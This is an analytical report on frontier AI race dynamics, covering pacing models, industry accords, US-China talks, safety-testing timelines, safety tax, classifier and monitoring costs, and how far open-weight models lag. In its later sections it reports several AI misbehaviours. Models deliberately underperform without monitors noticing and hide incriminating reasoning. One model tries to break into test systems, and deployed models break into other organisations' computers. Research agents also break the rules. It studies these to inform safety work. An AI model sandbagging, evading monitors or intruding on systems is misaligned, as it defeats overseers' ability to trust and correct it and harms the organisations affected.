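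A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. "Pacing" means advancing at speed g, exactly as fast as safety knowledge does, while "racing" means going at full speed. Racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed, and this determines how the firms behave:

1. If both race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard from racing is lower than this, the extra growth is worth the danger to both of them, and they won't pace forever.
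2. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)α in growth. If the hazard is higher than this, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.
3. Between the two values, each firm will pace if the other does and race if the other does. This is the assurance game again.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing, and 0.3396 if it slows until its rival draws level and then has to resume racing. The firm races because its rival wouldn't slow down too, even though the safer course would have lowered its payoff by only about 1.5%. If safety knowledge advanced at 0.9 of top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore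 makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by pacing.

In the model, a careful leader has to give up its lead to reach the pacing outcome, slowing down while its rival goes at full speed and catches up. It will do this only if safety knowledge isn't too far behind, because a long wait would mean too much lost growth and too much danger from the AI it already has. A company that plans to race now and slow down later may therefore find, when the time comes, that it would rather keep racing.

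### Hidden models

Agreements to pace development also depend on each firm seeing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a model internally and deploying it where rivals can see it. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before anyone can respond, where g is the rate at which safety knowledge advances as a fraction of top speed. If g is one half and the lag is four months, the firm gains two months of full-speed progress. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models for roughly four months before making them generally available.

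Firms won't pace if the hazard is low and can pace if it is high enough, regardless of the lag before rivals notice a firm speeding up. At hazards in between, they can pace only if the lag is shorter than a critical length. With a longer lag, a firm gains more from pulling ahead unnoticed than it loses in the race that follows. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let outside evaluators track their internal models, which would shorten or remove the lag.

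In the 2013 model, where teams choose only once, knowing a rival's capability often made teams more reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a rival that cheats by racing too, and they need that information to know when to do so.

An evaluator would only have to tell rivals how fast a company is moving and could keep the company's methods secret. METR's study of Anthropic came close to this, but its estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. With measurements that imprecise, an evaluator could miss a company moving 50% faster than an agreement allowed.

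### What people in the industry have asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, made the dilemma public in July 2026. The signatories write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

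The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories want the ability to slow this research but are not yet asking anyone to use it. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories disagree about what should follow. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, would prefer the laboratories to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Sutskever, who had accepted Alexander's reasoning in 2016, also signed and commented that pacing would work only if it was international.

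Amodei's September essay went further and called for a slowdown to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, setting capability thresholds that would call for extra caution, and creating a path to shared standards. The Korea Times opinion piece *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) called this a strong baseline but said no single company could supply it. Other critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

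Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, want governments to prepare for pacing without committing to it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues propose that governments decide in advance at what point automated AI research would be too dangerous. Past that threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, partly because a government might carry it out badly.

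The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose members include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has the most ambitious plan. According to Axios' *First look*, the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would advance slowly together and be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

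A company that reveals everything but its weights gives Dr. Amoral the plans, a danger Alexander would have recognised. The proposal is safer than OpenAI's original promise only if the slowdown also binds Dr. Amoral. He could then read the findings but couldn't legally rush ahead with them. If the slowdown collapses after years of openness, the careful builders will have little lead left.

### An accord without a speed limit

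The companies have so far agreed to much less. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to make sure those controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone can build AI.

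Gan uses a model of three laboratories to estimate what such an agreement could achieve. A laboratory will wait another month only if the delay removes enough danger to justify it. A laboratory in a race requires the delay to remove 33 times as much danger as the three would require if they decided together. A small part of this difference exists because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds. Most of it comes from competition for commercial leadership. The agreement does not change that competition, so the laboratories in the model race as fast as before.

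The table gives Gan's figures for the chance of catastrophe under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race | 75% |
| One slows almost to a halt and the others respond | 57% |
| All spend 25% of computing power on safety instead of 5%, with no speed limit | 54% |
| A common speed rule that delays the result by at most 12 months | 47% |
| A common speed rule with no limit on the delay | 6% |

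The third row is a generous guess at what the accord's audits might achieve by making companies take more care. The laboratories respond by putting more computing power into capability research, which cancels much of the benefit. In the last row, the most dangerous period grows from 18 months to 69, and capability research falls to 0.06% of computing power, or almost nothing. Few companies would accept that, so the 47% row is probably a better guide to what a politically realistic rule would do.

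If the race carries a 25% risk instead of the assumed 75%, an unlimited common rule reduces it to about 4%. The conclusion depends more on what happens during the delay. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows over time, and finds that without this, racing laboratories would not slow down and a common rule would not make them, because waiting would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems. Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism therefore weakens the case for merely slowing down. If nobody is learning how to control superintelligence, building it more slowly leads to the same outcome, which helps explain why they want to stop.

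A common rule could also conflict with competition law, because companies that agree to slow down are agreeing to compete less. Gan thinks regulators could distinguish an agreement on the pace of research from one on prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting agreements on pace from competition law would be harmless.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An American rule would leave out China, and the two governments have only begun to discuss AI. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported in May 2026 that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents and to hold the next round of talks in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Xi said AI should always remain under human control. Trump, who weeks earlier had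 asked American companies not to slow down, said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He had earlier suggested that the two countries might discuss how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

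None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected an arrangement for reporting incidents but no broader agreement on governing AI. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

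In an assurance game, though, even modest contact can help, because two states that would each pause if the other did need some way to learn that about each other. The United States and China have reached one narrow agreement before, in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give up anything it wanted for that agreement, but both would have to give up a great deal to slow AI.

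### Checking and cheating

World leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in September. Aguirre (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, then welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions. The main difficulty is that each side must be able to catch the other cheating, because even if everyone agrees to slow down equally, a builder who secretly speeds up gains as much of a lead as before.

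Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. The chips that train it are easier to count, and a group of researchers relies on this in their plan for a "hardwired pause", described in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. The world would stop making chips that can train frontier models, but factories would still make chips that can only run approved models. People would therefore keep the benefits of existing AI, while older training chips would gradually go out of use.

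They argue that this is enforceable because so few companies can make the necessary equipment. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years, and a cheat would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were doing something else.

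An agreement between the United States and China to slow down would limit the number of builders who could cheat. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75% and China's at 15%, so the agreement would cover about 90% of it, and a Dr. Amoral in a third country would have trouble finding the hardware.

The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous model takes 400,000 chips to train today and the number halves every year. After ten years it would take about 400, which someone could hide in an ordinary building. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers test new methods on the same kinds of chips, but a hardware ban would still work only for a limited time.

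Writers also disagree about what to do first. The Korea Times piece calls for an immediate slowdown, to allow time to develop verification. Fist and colleagues would develop verification before deciding whether to slow down, and in the meantime they want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a bigger lead makes the leader more willing to pause but gives the follower more reason to race. A state that is level with its rival will join a mutual pause once C reaches 1.6, but if the rival leads by 0.2, C has to reach about 3.6. A larger American lead might therefore make it safer for the United States to offer a pause, but make China less likely to accept.

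## How much time and performance safety costs

The three rival views rest on different answers to four factual questions: how much time and performance a builder loses by making an AI safe, how fast rivals copy published work, whether careful builders stay careful under pressure, and whether finishing first decides the outcome. Alexander's argument depends on safety causing significant delays or losses in performance. If a safe AI took no longer to build than an unsafe one, and worked as well, Dr. Amoral would gain nothing by being careless.

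Safety can put a builder at a disadvantage in four ways. Testing takes calendar time, safety training can make a model worse at other tasks, and safeguards use computing power every time someone uses the model. The people and computers that work on safety also can't work on capability at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues combined these effects into a single number, but they differ a lot in size.

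### From months of testing to days

GPT-4, released in March 2023, is the usual example of a model tested patiently. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of o3, released in April 2025, had only days. A test that short would have missed some of what the GPT-4 testers found. According to Windows Central, a person familiar with the work said that testers found dangerous capabilities two months in.

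In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the published figures for outside testers, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checking some of it by hand. The table shows some of these figures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

| Model | Release | Time outside testers had |
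|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days (METR) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days (METR) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 15 days to three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | three weeks (METR) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days (UK AISI) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days (UK AISI) |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days (SecureBio) |

These figures have gaps. Many companies disclosed nothing, and testers had varying amounts of time with the same model. The length of access also doesn't show how much testing was done. Outside testers had versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, but Windows Central cites a report that OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run its tests.

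The times dropped a long way after GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the published figures for later models show no steady decline and vary between a few days and about three weeks. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. GPT-5 came close, since METR got access four weeks before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

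The length of a safety test depends partly on how long a company is willing to wait, and competition affects that. Short tests therefore don't necessarily mean that safety requires little time or money, although many new models are updates of ones that testers already know, and rerunning an old test is quick. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers complained of having days instead of weeks, and of sharing a single connection to the model with capped usage. One of them, Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp, had been asked for a harder cybersecurity test. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

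OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives a better idea of how long a deliberate delay lasts. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it would expand its testing before any release. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days later, on 3 September. That figure is only a rough measure of the delay, because some of the time would have gone on ordinary preparation and OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training before the announcement. Anthropic took about four months to put its Mythos-class models on general release.

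In mid-2026, at least two companies were five or six months behind the leaders, so a leading company would have stayed ahead of both after either delay. But OpenAI and Anthropic were about level, so even a one-day delay by one could have let the other take the lead.

Some testing doesn't have to delay a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a one-month assessment that wasn't tied to a launch. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, wants outsiders to test models during training, because a badly behaved model could do harm before it is released. But a builder who takes the results seriously will sometimes have to stop training and wait for them.

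### Capability lost to safety training

Researchers call the loss of ability that comes with safety training the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives a formal definition for reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. If J(θ₀) is the model's score on reasoning tests before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterwards, then

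**safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ)**

whenever the score has fallen, and zero otherwise.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affects reasoning in s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it in five passes through 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one version of the training data, DirectRefusal, each response was a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The other version, SafeChain, included long chains of thought. They then tested the model's reasoning on three sets of difficult mathematics and science questions, and its safety on 1,000 new harmful questions.

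| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but took away more than the model had gained from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the model's score by seven points and left the model almost twice as harmful as it had been before it learned to reason. On another model, LIMO32B, a builder using SafeChain would have lost eight points on the science score without gaining any safety, since the share of harmful answers rose by a point.

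These are large losses from just 10 to 15 minutes of safety training on eight high-end chips. But the method was crude. Huang and colleagues added safety at the end, without mixing in reasoning exercises to preserve what the model already knew, and a model that sees a thousand examples of brief thinking may learn to think briefly. They tested three models, all built on the same base model. A frontier developer with a large safety team should do much better.

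Later work suggests that the performance loss from safety training can be much smaller. One approach freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. *SAVeR²* describes training on examples of moderate difficulty, with rewards that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that such methods reduce the loss but still leave a slight one.

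Comparisons of finished models are more encouraging still. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study by Huawei researchers, tested 32 models with prompts designed to get harmful answers, and the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI. This shows that a model can be both good at reasoning and hard to misuse. It doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because comparing different companies' models can't show how capable each would have been without safety training. OpenAI similarly claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also refused fewer harmless ones.

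### What safeguards cost to run

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic does this with "constitutional classifiers", smaller AI models that screen for conversations about making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

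A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a system that was cheaper and harder to fool. They got there in three steps:

1. They replaced the separate checks on questions and answers with one classifier that reads both together. This caught more attacks but cost 50% more to run than the old system.
2. They put a cheap classifier in front to screen everything, so that only about a tenth of conversations reached the expensive one. Together with newer models and other efficiencies, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.
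3. They replaced the cheap classifier with a "probe", a simple calculation on numbers that the main model produces anyway while writing its answer. The final system cost about a fortieth as much as the one in step 1.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a figure of roughly 1%, which fits the 0.9% you get by increasing 23.7% by half and dividing by 40. The refusal rate on harmless questions fell to 0.05%. In 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found one trick that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions in the test.

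So the running cost of this safeguard fell by more than 95% in about a year, and a careless rival would save almost nothing by doing without it. This is the best evidence against the idea that safety must be expensive. But the classifiers protect against Dr. Evil by stopping people from misusing a model that otherwise does what they ask, whereas Alexander was worried about an AI that nobody controls.

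The most immediate safeguard against that danger is to have another AI read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well a monitor could tell from the reasoning what models of different sizes were doing. It found that a small model that thinks for a long time can be almost as capable as a large one that thinks briefly, and much easier to monitor. Choosing the small model takes more computing power and gives up a little capability, which OpenAI calls the "monitorability tax". The researchers trained each model only once and tested mainly mathematics, science and coding, so the size of the tax in other areas is uncertain.

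OpenAI now checks every public use of Astra that involves tools, such as browsing or running code, "with significant compute cost", though it doesn't give a figure. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) also warns customers that the checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

This penalty could grow. OpenAI had found that earlier reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when they knew someone was monitoring it. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol did and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. A future design might not write its reasoning in words at all, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that models which reason in strings of numbers are harder to monitor. If such a design were much more capable, Dr. Amoral could use it while a careful builder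 would have to do without it. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes splitting a model into specialised parts that people can inspect more easily. It suggests that comparable designs have had a penalty of only a few percent, but it doesn't test the idea.

### Staff and computing power

Diverted effort is the hardest part to measure. The paper on the cheaper classifiers has nearly thirty authors, so Anthropic cut its computing bill partly by using the time of skilled researchers who could have worked on something else.

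Gan's model compared laboratories that use 5% of their computing power for safety with ones that use 25%. As a rough calculation, if progress on capability were proportional to the computing power behind it, moving from 5% to 25% would stretch twelve months of progress to just over fifteen. A builder who did this alone would lose about three months to its rivals each year. The true figure is probably lower, because the last fifth of a company's computers usually adds less than the first. But even half that loss would use up a six-month lead in about four years, even if safety work never delayed a release.

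### Safety work that pays for itself

Many people in the industry would object to counting all of this as lost time or performance. Customers want a model that follows instructions, doesn't invent facts and doesn't delete their files, and making it behave that way is largely safety work.

Training from human feedback is the standard example. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, showed that they could train an AI by asking people which of two pieces of behaviour they preferred. They wanted a way to give machines goals that nobody could write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the method on GPT-3, and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a version trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original with 175 billion. The method then became part of ChatGPT. The survey on trustworthiness describes studies in which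 the same kind of training made models worse at translation and reading comprehension, so there was a tax, but customers were plainly happy to accept it.

Agents strengthen the commercial case for safety, because a model that acts on its own can do more damage than one that only produces text. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra some of the hardest tasks from a hacking test and planted tempting ways to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. With its safeguards switched off, Sol tried to break in 56% of the time. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks honestly. A company that gives an agent access to its computers would pay more for one that behaves like Astra.

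The race argument depends on some safety work being unprofitable, because Dr. Amoral will also do any safety work that helps him sell his product. Dr. Good is at a disadvantage only when she takes precautions that customers don't notice or don't want. Customers notice a lost file or a needless refusal within minutes, but nobody can notice that a model would behave badly in a situation that hasn't come up yet. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to spend six months looking for such a situation.

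### Whether AI can do the safety work

Using AI for safety work might shrink that remainder. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an AI agent that reduces safety failures such as flattery and political bias in other models, with little human help. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether models that help build their successors could also help make those successors safe.

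In August, a larger study followed, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including deception, flattery and cheating at tasks. Five agents worked on each problem at once, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, thought of a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score, and tried again. The agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model. A monitor checked their code for rule violations, and a separate program ran the tests.

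Each new method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. According to Anthropic, the agents scored between 26% and 96%, depending on the problem. On deception they averaged 85%, while experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. The methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour.

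Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people favors the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to come up with an idea and could not improve it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

The study is also relevant to the safety tax. Anthropic's summary says the agents fixed all ten problems "without degrading capabilities", but an appendix to the full report shows that scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten winning methods. For five of them, the fall was between 9.5 and 12 points, a loss that would matter to a builder selling the model. The methods still passed because the test was too short to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

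A second experiment was closer to what a company would do. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's usual safety training. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Sonnet was working directly to raise the score that the researchers then reported. But if a few days of machine time can do most of a job that now takes a company much longer, that would shorten the part of Dr. Good's delay spent training out known faults.

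Whether faster safety work helps Dr. Good in the race depends on how much AI also speeds up her rivals. Suppose she has a twelve-month lead and a six-month safety delay. If AI makes capability research three times as fast, a rival can close that lead in four months. To stay ahead, she needs AI to speed up her safety work by more than half. Otherwise, she loses a race she would have won without AI, even if her safety work goes faster.

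Chen and colleagues warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour and a test graded it automatically. Harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and new or rare ones have no test. Capability research gets quick feedback more often because it is usually easy to tell whether a program runs or a proof is correct.

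### Testing a system that can outwit its testers

Nearly all the time and performance losses above come from dealing with faults that a tester can recognise on sight. Alexander was thinking of a different kind of testing, in which Dr. Good has to be confident that an AI more capable than she is will behave well in situations she can't try out beforehand. This could require giving up far more time and performance.

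Rare faults are hard to rule out partly because doing so takes so many tests. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less often than about 3 times in *n*. Ruling out a fault that appears once in a million tasks therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on a simulation of more than 54,000 real tasks, which is a lot by current standards. A fault that never appeared in that many tasks could still occur once in 18,000, or about 55 times a day on a service that handles a million tasks daily.

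More tests may not fix this, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently in use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, leading its developer to release it without the safeguards it needs. In OpenAI's tests, researchers told Astra to underperform on purpose, and it did so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI hasn't reported Astra doing this unprompted. But if a model can underperform undetected, even a million clean tests are weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

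Testers have already missed serious faults in weaker systems. After Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, Anthropic said its audits before release had found no sign of misbehaviour that severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but says it is still difficult to find a model's most worrying tendencies before release. Apollo Research (2026) argues that agents are inherently harder to predict and verify because they choose their own way of reaching a goal. So the few days or weeks that companies spend on testing weren't always enough even for the models of 2026. The earlier measurements showed small losses of time and performance partly because they covered less safety work than Dr. Good would accept.

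An optimist can reply that in a gradual takeoff, each model is only a little stronger than the last, so a model that people already trust can help test the next one. OpenAI's monitoring research offers some support. Weaker monitors did better when they had more time to think, and improved faster when they could read the other model's reasoning. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is another small example. The two models were two points apart on Epoch's index, which is about seven weeks of progress at the pace since 2024. If the method keeps working over steps of that size, the time and performance lost to safety might grow slowly enough for a careful builder to plan for them. In a hard takeoff, the method would have to work over a much larger step, and no one has estimated how long Dr. Good would then have to test.

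## How quickly published work reaches careless builders

Dr. Good has time to test only if her lead over her rivals is longer than the testing takes. Alexander opposed openness, arguing that publishing lets them catch up at once. But how fast they catch up depends on what she publishes. In *Clopen AI* (2016), the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed.

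### What a builder can publish

A laboratory can release a model's weights, describe its methods for building capable systems, share its safety techniques, or announce that it has found something dangerous. The table shows how each would affect Dr. Good's race against Dr. Amoral.

| What Dr. Good publishes | Copying delay | Her lead in the next round | Safety delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Close to zero | Shorter, because rivals can build on the model | Perhaps slightly shorter, if outsiders help with testing |
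| Methods for building capable systems | Months, for rivals with enough chips | Shorter | Unchanged |
| Safety techniques | Nothing to copy, unless they also improve the model | Mostly unchanged | Shorter for every builder who uses them |
| Findings of danger | No plans to copy | Possibly shorter, because rivals learn what is possible | Longer for builders who take them seriously |

Releasing weights is the most drastic choice. The rival skips the engineering and the training, and anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out that a company running a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model, but loses these options for good once other people have copies. In return, users get a model that they can adapt and run in private,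 and that its maker can't later change or switch off. Some safety research, including work by AISI's staff, also requires access to weights.

Publishing safety techniques has nearly the opposite effect. If Dr. Good discovers how to do six months of testing in two months, she can tell everyone without hurting her position in the race.

### Bostrom on the near future and the distant one

In 2017, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu still regularly presented their newest AI research at conferences. Bostrom asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* whether this was wise, and reached different conclusions for the near and distant future.

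In the short run he favoured almost any kind of openness. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so giving it away spreads the benefit at very little cost. Over a slightly longer period he was less sure, because companies may do less research if competitors can use the results. But he thought some incentives to do research would survive. Copying takes time even when an idea is free, so whoever has it first keeps a brief monopoly. A company may also sell something else that the idea makes more valuable. Researchers like to publish because it shows future employers how good they are, which probably matters most to very able people early in their careers. That supports Sutskever's plan to recruit through openness, and it suggests that a secretive Dr. Good would have more trouble recruiting the best team.

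Bostrom's main worry about the long-term effects of openness was that it would bring competitors closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ mostly in how much computing power and data they have. He imagined a control method that takes six months to design, install and test, and that nobody can finish until the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead can stop and do this, but if the lead is only a month, a less careful developer would overtake it. Bostrom added that a large enough pool of competitors would probably contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

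He made a similar point about performance. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer far ahead could accept this for a while and use the time to find a better control method or arrange a worldwide agreement against the unsafe kind. A developer with a close rival would have to choose between safety and keeping the lead. This argument assumes that the lead is worth keeping, but not that AI jumps from cow-level to superhuman in a month, so some of the evidence against Alexander's version doesn't apply to it.

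A footnote in the paper gives a small model of how openness helps small teams. Building an AI takes some number of key ideas, and each researcher finds each idea at the same steady rate. Suppose a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any given idea in the time available. A team of ten then has a 63% chance, which is 6.6 times as high. If the AI needs five ideas and nobody shares, the team is about 13,000 times as likely as a lone researcher to find all five. If everyone shares and only the last idea is missing, the team is only 6.6 times as likely to find it. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out hardware. Where hardware is the bottleneck, he expected openness to favour whoever is already rich enough to buy computers. But the model shows how publication could give Dr. Amoral a plausible chance of building an AI where there was almost none before.

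Bostrom thought a laboratory could get the benefits of openness without most of the danger by starting open and closing later. Whatever it publishes long before the critical stage will probably have spread by then anyway. OpenAI's leaders had privately settled on roughly this plan in January 2016. But Bostrom objected that a reversible policy doesn't guarantee that anyone will share the benefits of advanced AI, and that guarantee was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

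His conclusions also depend on whose interests count. Nearly 1% of humanity dies each year, so someone who cares mostly about people alive today might accept a tighter race if it brought life-saving AI sooner, while giving future generations equal weight would make avoiding extinction much more important.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Bostrom had no measurements of how quickly rivals catch up. The nearest thing available now is the lag of open-weight models, which is how long ago a closed model reached the score that the best open one has today. Epoch AI measured this on its Capabilities Index in October 2025, and Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 for models released since January. AISI measured it for hacking, as did Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The newest figures are from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight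 Models?*

| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) and 177 days (Amazon's Ergo) |

AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short hacking problems, with five attempts at each. The other included a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short problems as the best closed models from February. On the long attack it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap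 between open and closed models had narrowed. Barry's later figure comes from different tests and doesn't show that the gap has since widened.

That lag doesn't measure how open models compare with the best closed ones now. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when Z.ai released it, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In April, two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat them.

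Epoch's data for May 2026 show the same problem. The open Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, close to the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored nearly eight points higher. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, an eight-point gap takes almost seven months to close. So an open model can roughly match a closed model from five months ago and still be more than five months behind the best one.

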